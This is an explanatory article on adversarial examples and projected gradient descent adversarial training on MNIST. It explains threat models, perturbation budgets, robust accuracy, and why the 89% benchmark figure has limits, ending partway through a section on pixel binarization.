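# Projected gradient descent attacks and adversarial training on MNIST: what the robustness benchmark measures and what it misses

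## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and the MNIST digits

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning classifier give the wrong answer. In the usual case, an attacker slightly changes the pixel values of an image that a network had labeled correctly. The network then puts the image in another class, often with high confidence, though a person sees the same thing as before. This is a security problem for systems with hostile users, such as malware filters. It also suggests that image classifiers rely on different features than people do.

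Much of the early measurement of adversarial robustness used MNIST, a public collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues at MIT (2017) trained an MNIST classifier on digits altered by an attack called projected gradient descent. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, they reported more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their test suite. That figure became a reference point for the field, but its meaning depends on how far the attacker could move the pixels, how that distance is measured, and how hard anyone searched for a change that fools the classifier.

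### How the phenomenon came to light

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the closest image x′ that the network would label l. Solving that directly is hard, so they minimised a sum of two terms instead:

$$c\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{loss}_l(x'),\qquad x'\in[0,1]^n$$

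The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the wrong label. They repeated the search with different values of c until they found the smallest change that still produced the error.

On MNIST, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel (where 0 is blank and 1 is full ink) gave an error rate of 100%, while random Gaussian noise of the same size gave 2.2 to 2.6%. The 100% alone is unsurprising, because the search ran against the network being tested and continued until it succeeded. The comparison with noise is more informative, because it shows that the networks classified most images correctly under random changes of that size and failed only on particular changes. Szegedy and colleagues also found that other networks often misclassified the altered images, including networks with a different architecture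 or different training images, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one set of weights.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation of adversarial examples that uses only a dot product. If a classifier computes a score w·x, with one weight per pixel, then adding a change η to the image shifts the score by w·η. When no pixel may change by more than ε, the most damaging η changes every pixel by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the shift is 196m, though no pixel has changed by more than a quarter of its range. With random noise, the increases and decreases in the score tend to cancel, and the expected shift is zero.

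Neural networks are not linear, but the same authors argued that their components behave linearly enough for the trick to carry over. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the network's loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) with respect to the pixels and takes one step:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. At ε = 0.25, this single step raised a simple one-layer classifier's error on the MNIST test set to 99.9%. A deeper "maxout" network reached 89.4% error, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The success of such a crude attack is decent evidence that near-linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples, but weaker evidence for the authors' claim that linearity is the main cause in deep networks.

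### The MNIST digits

LeCun, Cortes and Burges assembled the MNIST collection from two sets of digits held by NIST, the US standards institute (*The MNIST Database*). Census Bureau employees wrote one set and high-school students wrote the other. The collection has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and no writer contributed to both. The first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, which matters to anyone who tests on only part of the data.

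Preparing the MNIST digits removed much of the variation in ordinary handwriting. Each digit started as a pure black-and-white scan. The makers shrank it to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed it in a 28 by 28 field with its centre of mass in the middle. Resizing smoothed the edges of the strokes, which produced the grey values. The files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 (background) to 255 (ink), and researchers usually divide by 255, which turns each image into 784 numbers between 0 and 1. Most of these numbers are at or near 0 or 1. Goodfellow and colleagues called the images "essentially binary", meaning that each pixel is roughly either ink or no ink.

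MNIST was nearly solved as a plain recognition task before the work on robustness began. Its makers' table of results lists test errors of 12.0% for a linear classifier, 0.95% for the convolutional network LeNet-5, and 0.23% for a committee of 35 convolutional networks from 2012. A network that misclassifies nine in ten altered digits may therefore be nearly perfect on the unaltered ones.

### What the attacker may do

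A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence because, they argue, a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, an attacker with no limits could paint a different digit over the original.

An attacker may seek any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). MNIST robustness scores normally count any wrong label as a successful attack.

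A perturbation budget, written ε, usually limits how far the attacker may move the altered image from the original. To keep the image valid, attacks also clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1.

A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters but may be able to submit images and see the network's probabilities, or only its predicted label. Attacks that use only the label are called decision-based. A black-box attacker may instead build adversarial examples against a substitute network and hope that they transfer. Carlini and colleagues argue that white-box testing should be the standard, following an old principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. If no white-box attacker can succeed, no black-box attacker can either, but the converse does not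 hold.

They add that if a defence claims to withstand changes up to ε = 1.5 measured by one distance metric, an attack that succeeds with changes that are small under a different metric has not broken the claim. Such an attack still shows how little the claim covers.

### Four ways to measure a change

Four distances recur in the MNIST literature:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.
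- ℓ2 is the square root of the summed squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ0 is the number of pixels changed, by whatever amount.

For a change v with entries v₁ to vₙ, the first three come from a single formula, with p = 2 for ℓ2, p = 1 for ℓ1, and ℓ∞ as the limit when p grows without bound:

$$\lVert v\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}|v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

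Two changes to an MNIST digit show how differently the four measures of perturbation size behave. The first changes all 784 pixel values by 0.3, which turns the background grey and fades the ink. The second changes only 20 pixels, but flips each one completely, from blank to ink or ink to blank.

| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels by 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 235 | 784 |
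| 20 pixels flipped completely | 1 | about 4.5 | 20 | 20 |

(The 8.4 is √784 × 0.3, and the 4.5 is √20.) The flipped pixels are more than three times as large a change as the grey wash in ℓ∞, but the grey wash is larger by the other three measures. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 permits the grey wash and forbids the 20 flips, while an ℓ2 budget of 5 does the reverse.

This limits what robustness under one distance can guarantee under another. A network that withstands every change within ℓ∞ 0.3 also withstands every change within ℓ2 0.3. The guarantee doesn't extend to larger ℓ2 budgets, because an attacker can use the whole budget on one pixel and exceed the ℓ∞ limit. Some changes within ℓ∞ 0.3 have an ℓ2 size of 8.4, but an attacker with that ℓ2 budget could also flip 70 pixels completely, and the ℓ∞ result doesn't cover those images. Robustness to ℓ2 changes larger than 0.3 therefore has to be measured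 separately.

Papers also use different units. The 0.06 that Szegedy and colleagues reported is an average over pixels, and multiplying it by 28 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. *Foolbox* (2017), a software package for running attacks, also includes a mean absolute change, which is ℓ1 divided by the number of pixels. Work on colour photographs often states ε on a scale from 0 to 255, where the MNIST budget of 0.3 would be 76.5.

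Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances because earlier work had used them, and said that no such distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

### Robust accuracy, and what a failed attack is worth

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under the worst change the budget allows. Write f for the classifier, D for the chosen distance, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the N test images with their labels:

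$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\big\{\,i:\ f(x')=y_i\ \text{for every legal } x' \text{ with } D(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon\,\big\}$$

A test image counts as an error if the model misclassifies any x′ within the budget. At ε = 0 the formula gives ordinary test accuracy, and the value cannot rise as ε grows. Mądry and colleagues use a related measure, the highest loss that any allowed change can cause, averaged over images, because training needs a quantity with a gradient. Other papers drop the fixed budget and report the mean or median size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image.

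Nobody can compute robust accuracy by trying every allowed perturbation. Even an attacker who can only move each of the 784 pixels up or down by exactly 0.3 has 2⁷⁸⁴ options, about 10²³⁶. Random sampling does not help much. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Researchers therefore run attacks, which are guided searches. Finding a misclassified x′ proves that the network is not robust on that image, but a failed search may mean either that the network is robust there or that the attack searched badly. The score after an attack counts every failed search in the network's favour, so it is always equal to or higher than the true robust accuracy.

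Weak attacks can make a network look far more robust than it is. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier one, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote new attacks that found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried, including MNIST digits. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) retested two defences for photographs that had each scored 75% under the attacks first used to evaluate them. Under a stronger search, one fell below 10% and the other to 0%. A common cause is gradient masking, where a network's gradients misdirect attacks although adversarial examples exist. One symptom is a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one, which should hardly ever happen because the white-box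 attacker has strictly more information.

Running several attacks gives a tighter estimate of robust accuracy if the results are combined image by image. If each of ten attacks breaks a different tenth of the test images, the network scores 90% against any single attack, but 0% when an image counts as lost if any of the ten breaks it. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommended this way of counting for that reason. The result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

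An estimate from below requires proof. For some networks one can show mathematically that no allowed change to a given test image alters the correct prediction, and the share of images with such a proof is the certified accuracy. The true value lies in between:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}$$

If proofs cover 6,000 of the 10,000 MNIST test images and attacks break 1,000, robust accuracy is between 60% and 90%, and 3,000 images are undecided. Only better proofs or attacks can narrow that range. Proofs take a lot of computation even for networks of modest size, and each one covers a particular test image, so even a perfect certified score would not guarantee robustness on digits outside the test set.

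### The assumption behind every budget

All of these scores compare the network's answer on the altered image with the label of the original, and no person relabels the altered image. This makes sense only if no change within the budget alters what the image shows, which Carlini and colleagues identify as the assumption that motivates the whole definition. Uesato and colleagues point out that when ε is small enough for the true label to hold throughout the allowed region, one can search for errors without knowing the correct answer for every possible image.

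Ideally, an attack would search the set of all images that people would give the original label. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) calls that set fuzzy, because it depends on human perception, and treats the budget as a computable stand-in that lies wholly inside it. For MNIST, the usual argument comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who gave it for ε = 0.25. If a pixel means ink or no ink, a shift of a quarter of the range doesn't change its meaning, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. That argument applies to ℓ∞ budgets but not to a budget that lets the attacker flip whole pixels. If an allowed change did turn a 3 into an 8, the benchmark would still count "3" as correct and "8" as an error.

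## The 2017 MIT network trained against projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues first defined precisely what a robust classifier should achieve, then derived a training method from that definition, whereas many earlier defences aimed to stop particular attacks. They fixed a set S of allowed perturbations, which for MNIST contained every change of at most 0.3 to each pixel. They intended S to capture changes that leave an image looking similar to people, and left better measures of similarity to future research.

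### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that any allowed change could cause:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta),\qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is the change to the image. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over the distribution 𝒟 of labelled digits, which in practice is an average over the training set.

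The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the change that does the most damage while the parameters stay fixed. The minimum outside the brackets is the trainer's problem of finding parameters that keep this worst-case damage small. Adjusting θ can alter which change is the worst, so the trainer has to keep attacking the network throughout training. Mądry and colleagues trace this form of objective to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s.

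A small value of ρ, the average worst-case loss, would guarantee that few images are vulnerable. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If it stays below ln 2 (about 0.69) for every allowed change to an image, the correct label always has a probability above one half, so no allowed change can cause an error. A ρ of 0.07 would therefore mean that at most about a tenth of the images are vulnerable. The guarantee requires the true maximum loss for each image, which may be higher than the highest loss an attack finds.

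An attack that maximises the loss can also miss an input that causes an error. Suppose one allowed version of a 3 gets probability 0.40 for "3" and at most 0.30 for any other digit. The network classifies it correctly, with a loss of 0.92. Another allowed version gets 0.45 for "3" and 0.50 for "8", which is an error with a loss of only 0.80. The attack would return the first, harmless version. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that using the loss as a substitute for the error rate explains why adversarial training has given less robustness than people hoped.

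### From one step to many

Computing the inner maximum exactly is infeasible because the loss has many separate peaks as a function of the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) instead treats the loss as linear near the original image and takes the single step that would then increase it most. This finds the exact maximum if the loss is linear over the whole allowed region, but otherwise it is only an approximation. At ε = 0.3 that region is large, and the approximation is poor for neural networks.

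Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes a new gradient after each. It starts at a random point x⁰ in the allowed region and repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

Taking the sign of the gradient moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by exactly the step size α, which makes α easier to choose. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has left the allowed region back into it. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel so that it stays within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues credit the multi-step version to earlier work by Alexey Kurakin and others.

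To see how the parts of the update fit together, suppose a pixel has an original value of 0.10, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.01. The budget alone would allow values from −0.20 to 0.40, but a pixel cannot be negative, so the allowed range is 0 to 0.40. In this example, the random start puts the pixel at 0.385.

| Step | Sign of the gradient | Value before clipping | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
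| 1 | + | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| 2 | + | 0.405 | 0.400 |
| 3 | − | 0.390 | 0.390 |
| 4 | − | 0.380 | 0.380 |

Step 2 moves the pixel past the edge of its range, and the projection returns it to 0.400. At step 3 the gradient has changed sign because the other 783 pixels have also moved, and the effect of ink at one position depends on the ink elsewhere. FGSM computes the sign only once, at the original image, so it cannot adjust to this change.

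Forty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.40. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so their allowed range is only about 0.3 wide and PGD can cross it from any starting point. A mid-grey pixel has a range of up to 0.6, which PGD may not fully cross. When the authors later tested other budgets, they used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, which is enough to cross any range.

### Training on attacked images

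Adversarial training runs this attack on every batch of training images and then updates the network on the results:

```
set θ to random values
repeat for many passes over the training set:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        x' = x + uniform random noise between -0.3 and 0.3
        clip x' to [0, 1]
        repeat 40 times:
            g  = gradient of L(θ, x', y) with respect to x'
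            x' = x' + 0.01 * sign(g)
            clip x' to [x - 0.3, x + 0.3], then to [0, 1]
        take one gradient descent step on L(θ, x', y) with respect to θ
```

The altered images keep their original labels, and the network never trains on the unaltered ones. The authors saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per batch, since each image gets a new random start whenever it comes up again. The main drawback is the training time. An attack with k steps adds k forward and backward passes to every update, so training takes about k + 1 times as long as usual, or 41 times with the MNIST settings.

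The last line of the procedure treats x′ as a fixed image, although x′ depends on θ. The authors justify this with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image, and δ*(θ) for the set of changes that attain it. If the allowed set is closed and bounded, and the gradient of the loss with respect to θ exists and varies continuously, then the slope of φ in any direction h is

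$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\delta^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

When only one allowed change to an image maximizes the loss, the gradient of the worst-case loss φ equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that altered image. The trainer can therefore find the altered image, hold it fixed and differentiate as usual.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that real networks break the theorem's assumptions. Their own network contains ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, and max-pooling units, which keep the largest of several values. Both have points where no gradient exists. Mądry and colleagues argue that these points have measure zero, so training will practically never land on one. This seems fair, and ordinary training of such networks relies on the same argument.

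The other problem is that PGD finds local peaks of the loss, and none of them is guaranteed to be the highest. The authors therefore apply the theorem to a smaller region S′ in which the peak that PGD found is the highest. The theorem then holds, but it shows only that an update lowers the loss against an attacker confined to S′. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" when the attack is approximate, and relies instead on the observation that adversarial training works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

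In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues exposed a more serious flaw. Mądry and colleagues had also claimed that when several changes tie for the worst, a descent step on any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. In fact, the step can raise it. Suppose a network has two parameters, and changes A and B tie on some image. The loss under A has gradient (1, 2) with respect to the parameters, and the loss under B has gradient (1, −2). Training on A alone moves the parameters by −η(1, 2), where η is a small step size. This lowers the loss under A by 5η but raises the loss under B by 3η, so the worst-case loss rises. Training on B alone fails in the same way. A step of −η(1, 0), which uses the average of the two gradients, lowers both losses.

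The original proof relied on the inference that, because moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss φ, moving the opposite way must lower it. This inference fails when adversarial examples tie for the highest loss, because φ has a kink there and can rise in both directions. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the replacement proposed by Latorre and colleagues collects several adversarial examples for each image and searches for the best weighted combination of their gradients.

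It is unclear how much this matters for the MNIST network. Exact ties are probably rare, but a training step has a finite length, so near-ties can cause the same trouble. The MIT researchers found many separate peaks of nearly equal height in their experiments. However, random starts spread the updates over different peaks from one pass to the next. Latorre and colleagues found that their method gave a steeper early rise in robustness on small colour photographs, but that standard PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values. They say current theory cannot explain this.

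The min-max form also does not guarantee that training converges. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) model adversarial training as a game in which the attacker and trainer take turns choosing their best response. They prove that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model, although the game has a unique equilibrium, which is robust.

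The case for adversarial training is therefore mostly empirical. Over about 100,000 training iterations on MNIST, the loss on attacked images fell steadily, and by the end the network classified every attacked training image correctly. The updates thus reduce the loss under PGD, but whether they reduce the true worst-case loss depends on how closely PGD approximates it.

### How good an attacker is PGD?

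Nobody can compute the true maximum for comparison, so Mądry and colleagues measured how much PGD's results varied across many runs on the same image. They used five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed region and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the adversarially trained networks had much lower losses.

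The runs ended at different images. The distances between the end points were close to what one would expect for random points in the allowed region, with angles near 90° between them. The loss dipped midway between two end points but stayed far above the loss at a random point. These results suggest many separate peaks, far apart and of similar height. Some of the successful perturbations even pointed against the gradient at the original image, which helps explain why a single step along that gradient can miss so much.

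The authors conjectured from this that no "first-order" attacker, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will find significantly higher peaks than PGD does. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every gradient-based attack. They compared this with cryptography, where a system need only resist attackers with realistic computing power. Since nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients, they thought robustness to first-order attackers would cover the attacks that matter in practice. They also argued that an attacker who can only query the network has less information and can at best estimate the gradients.

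The MIT researchers acknowledged that their experiments do not rule out "some isolated maxima with much larger function value". If one starting point in a million led to a much higher peak, their 100,000 random starts would have only about a 10% chance of finding it. The evidence shows that such peaks are hard to reach with this search, but a different search might reach them more easily.

All the runs also used the same gradients. If those gradients mislead the attack, every run can stall early, and the final losses will cluster as tightly as if every run had found a true maximum. The clustering is therefore good evidence that random starts matter little, but much weaker evidence that PGD comes near the maximum loss. A later revision of the paper acknowledges this problem for ℓ2 budgets, where PGD had badly overestimated this network's robustness.

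The comparison with cryptography is also loose. Cryptography assumes a limit on computing power that applies to every algorithm an attacker might run, while the first-order condition limits only the information the attacker uses. The conjecture does not cover trial-and-error attacks that ignore gradients, and these may succeed where the gradients are uninformative.

### The network and its scores

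The MNIST network was small even by the standards of 2017. It had two convolutional layers, one with 32 filters and one with 64, which slide small filters over the image to detect local patterns. Each was followed by a max-pooling layer that halved the image's height and width, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units came before the output. Adversarial training at ε = 0.3 lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered test images by 0.4 percentage points, from 99.2% with ordinary training to 98.8%.

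The accuracies below are for the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.3. For the middle column, Mądry and colleagues computed the attack on the network itself. For the right-hand column, they computed it on a separately trained copy with the same architecture and then fed the resulting images to the original network, as a black-box attacker might.

| Attack | White-box | Transferred from a copy |
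|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| PGD, 40 steps, targeted | 92.7% | |
| PGD, 40 steps, Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| The same, high-confidence version | 93.9% | 96.4% |

The well-known figure of "more than 89%" comes from the 89.3% in the fifth row. Of the 10,000 test images, the network misclassified 120 without any attack, 680 under the 40-step attack it had trained against, and 1,070 under the strongest attack. The strongest attack computes 2,000 gradients per image, compared with 40 for the 40-step attack.

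Accuracy was still falling as the attack used more computation. Going from one start to 20 lowered it by 2.8 points at 40 steps and 2.5 points at 100 steps. The network therefore classified about 280 images correctly after a single 40-step run but misclassified them after at least one of 20 runs. This qualifies the finding that random starts lead to similar losses, because a small difference in loss can decide whether an image is misclassified, and the score counts only misclassifications. These results give no reason to think that a 21st restart or a better attack would find no further errors. Accuracy would also be 89.3% or less if an image counted as an error whenever any attack in the table caused the network to misclassify it.

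The Carlini–Wagner loss replaces cross-entropy with the difference between the network's scores for the correct and incorrect labels, so it is more directly tied to misclassification. With a single start, it caused slightly fewer misclassifications than cross-entropy did. The mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error therefore doesn't seem to have made PGD miss many adversarial examples on this network.

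Transferred attacks lowered accuracy less than white-box attacks with the same settings, as expected, with one small exception that could be a sign of gradient masking. FGSM images made on a network with a different architecture lowered accuracy to 95.4%, compared with 95.6% for white-box FGSM. The gap is only about 20 images and involves the weakest attack, so it proves little, but it suggests that this network's gradient at the original image is a poor guide to where its errors are.

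The network classified every attacked training image correctly, but only 89 to 93% of attacked test images. It had enough capacity, and the training method worked well enough, to fit all 60,000 training digits under the PGD attack. The remaining errors occurred because this robustness did not extend to every new digit.

### Why small networks collapsed

Mądry and colleagues also trained a series of networks of increasing size. The smallest had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They doubled these numbers until they reached 16 times the original, which gives the main network's 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units.

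Even a very small network could learn to recognise digits with ordinary training, but small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same digit for every image. Such a network is useless, but when a network is too small to be both accurate and robust, giving up accuracy can lower its worst-case loss, which is what the min-max objective measures. A network that ignores its input and gives each digit a probability of about one tenth has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and no perturbation can raise it. A network that reads unaltered digits well but is confidently wrong on attacked ones has a far higher worst-case loss. In the paper's plots for ordinary MNIST networks, the loss under attack often climbed above 50.

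"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" gives a geometric explanation for why robust networks need to be larger. A network's decision boundary only has to separate points to classify unaltered images, but to be robust under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, it has to separate boxes around those points, each up to 2ε wide along each axis. A simple boundary that separates the points may cut through the corners of the boxes, so a boundary that avoids every box has to be more complicated. Consistent with this, PGD training reached a lower worst-case loss on larger networks.

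Even with ordinary training, larger networks resisted single-step attacks somewhat better, mostly at small perturbation budgets. Adversarial examples also transferred less well between larger networks. On PGD images made using one ordinarily trained network, a second network with the same architecture had 26.0% accuracy at the standard size and 35.0% with twice as many convolutional filters. White-box PGD reduced accuracy to 0.0% at both sizes.

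### Why training on FGSM images failed

FGSM needs one gradient where PGD needs 40, so it would be a much cheaper attack to train against. The authors tried it with the same architecture and budget:

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| On FGSM images | 92.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| On PGD images | 98.8% | 95.6% | 93.2% |

The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on attacked digits than on clean ones, which is a warning sign because an attack is supposed to make the task harder. For any given network and image, FGSM produces exactly one altered image, computed from the correct label. The perturbation can therefore carry information about the label, and the network can learn to use it. This effect is called label leaking. The network had fitted the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had gained no robustness to other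 nearby images.

The authors add that single-step training is reasonable for small budgets, where the loss is often nearly linear across the allowed region and FGSM finds images close to those that PGD finds. Single-step training is not reasonable at ε = 0.3 on MNIST.

The FGSM-trained network also shows how much a weak test can overstate robustness. It scored 99.9% under FGSM, higher than the PGD-trained network, and still scored 54.1% in a black-box test using PGD images made from a twin. Someone who ran only the black-box test might have called it partly robust, but white-box PGD made it misclassify every test image. An attack stronger than PGD could likewise lower the PGD-trained network's score, so its original score could not settle how robust it was.

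### Earlier min-max training

The min-max approach to adversarial examples predates the work of Mądry and colleagues, who name three papers from 2015 as its first explicit statements. One of these, *Understanding Adversarial Training* by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), has nearly the same objective, which is to minimise the loss at the worst point in an "uncertainty set" around each training image. Shaham and colleagues noted that one could use projected gradient descent to find that point, but judged a full search at every update impractical. Their algorithm takes one step to alter the image and one to update the network, so training takes about twice as long as usual.

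Their MNIST experiments looked encouraging. They began with a network that classified 99.09% of the test images correctly, and built 1,203 adversarial examples, all of which it misclassified. After retraining with single-step ℓ∞ perturbations, the network classified 79.96% of these examples correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary test images rose to 99.33%. Accuracy on the same adversarial examples was 76.55% after retraining with ℓ2 perturbations and 33.83% with ℓ1.

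But those 1,203 examples were made against the original network, so the retrained one faced only a transferred attack. Shaham and colleagues also made new examples against the retrained networks, using FGSM at various budgets, and found the networks much harder to fool than before. The networks may have had some real robustness at small budgets, but every attack in the paper took a single step, so the experiments don't show whether this was robustness or the kind of overfitting that gave the MIT group's FGSM-trained network its 99.9%.

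The MIT group's main additions were a stronger attack in both training and testing, and a study of whether that attack could be trusted. The group also disagreed with the common earlier view that the inner problem is too hard to solve and has to be linearised. An earlier study of adversarial training on ImageNet had reported that multi-step attacks took too much computation and brought no significant benefit. On MNIST, training with 40 steps instead of one raised accuracy under the 40-step attack from 0.0% to 93.2%.

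### Budgets above 0.3

According to Mądry and colleagues, Shaham's group reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7. They point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A classifier can give that grey image only one label, which is right for about a tenth of the digits, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy much above 10% at ε = 0.7. The 70% score shows only that FGSM was too weak an attack to find the grey image.

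This check sets an upper limit on meaningful ℓ∞ budgets for MNIST and requires no knowledge of the network. At ε = 0.3 the problem doesn't arise in the same way, because blank background can rise only to 0.3 and full ink can fall only to 0.7.

The MIT network's accuracy under PGD dropped sharply just above a budget of 0.3, well short of 0.5. At smaller budgets, accuracy was equal to or higher than at 0.3, as it must be in any sound measurement. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* suggests that the drop occurred because the network's first layer had learned pixel thresholds tuned to the exact budget used in training. On CIFAR-10, by comparison, accuracy declined smoothly as the budget grew. The MNIST score at 0.3 is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at 0.35, even though a person would hardly notice the difference.

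### Why it became the reference point

The work was easy for others to build on. Its threat model is simple. The attacker may change each pixel independently by up to 0.3, as long as its value stays between 0 and 1. Anyone can check whether an altered image obeys these rules, so people rarely dispute whether an attack counts. The attack is also easy to describe and has few settings, and later researchers could run it against their own defences.

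In *mnist challenge* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues released their training code, the network architecture and trained networks. They initially kept one network's weights secret and invited attacks on it, but published a cryptographic hash of the weights file in advance so that people could later confirm it was the same network. They released those weights on 19 October 2017, after which anyone could test a new attack with full access to the parameters and compare the result directly with everyone else's.

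This openness mattered because many other defences had failed soon after publication, often under attacks their authors had not tried. In the abstract of a 2023 paper, Latorre and colleagues called adversarial training with PGD the "gold standard" for robust networks, but also showed that part of its original justification was wrong.

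## Why thresholding pixels accounts for much of the MNIST result

The MIT network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect most of its parameters. In an appendix, they compared an ordinarily trained network with the two PGD-trained networks from their public challenge. In both PGD-trained networks, the first layer had shrunk to a few thresholds applied to individual pixels.

### What the first layer learned

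The PGD-trained networks used only three of the 32 filters in their first layer, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter multiplies one pixel by a constant and ignores the pixels around it. After the bias and the ReLU, the layer's output for a pixel with value x is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)=\max(0,\ \alpha x-\beta)$$

where α and β are constants. When α is positive, the output stays at zero until x passes β/α. The rest of the network therefore receives three copies of the digit, each with a different cut-off below which pixels count as blank.

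Thresholding protects the background because no allowed change can affect the layer's output at a pixel that starts more than ε below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.35, an attacker can raise every blank pixel to 0.3 and the layer still outputs zero for all of them. With a budget of 0.4, the attacker can raise all of those pixels above the cut-off. Cut-offs tuned to the training budget can therefore produce the sharp drop in accuracy just past 0.3.

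The later layers had changed too. Many second-layer weights were close to zero, while others were much larger than in the ordinary network, and only the filters connected to the three active channels mattered. The output layer's biases (constants that raise or lower each digit's score regardless of the image) were far from uniform and followed a similar pattern in both PGD-trained networks. Mądry and colleagues suggest that the network learned to predict some digits more cautiously because they are easier to attack. Adversarial training produced all of these features without anyone building them in by hand.

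### Why rounding removes most of the attack

Binarization, the simplest form of thresholding, sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. If an attack can change each pixel by at most 0.3, a blank pixel can rise only to 0.3, which still becomes 0, and a fully inked pixel can fall only to 0.7, which still becomes 1. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold. In MNIST, these are mostly the grey edges of strokes. For example, raising a pixel from 0.4 to 0.5 changes its binarized value from 0 to 1.

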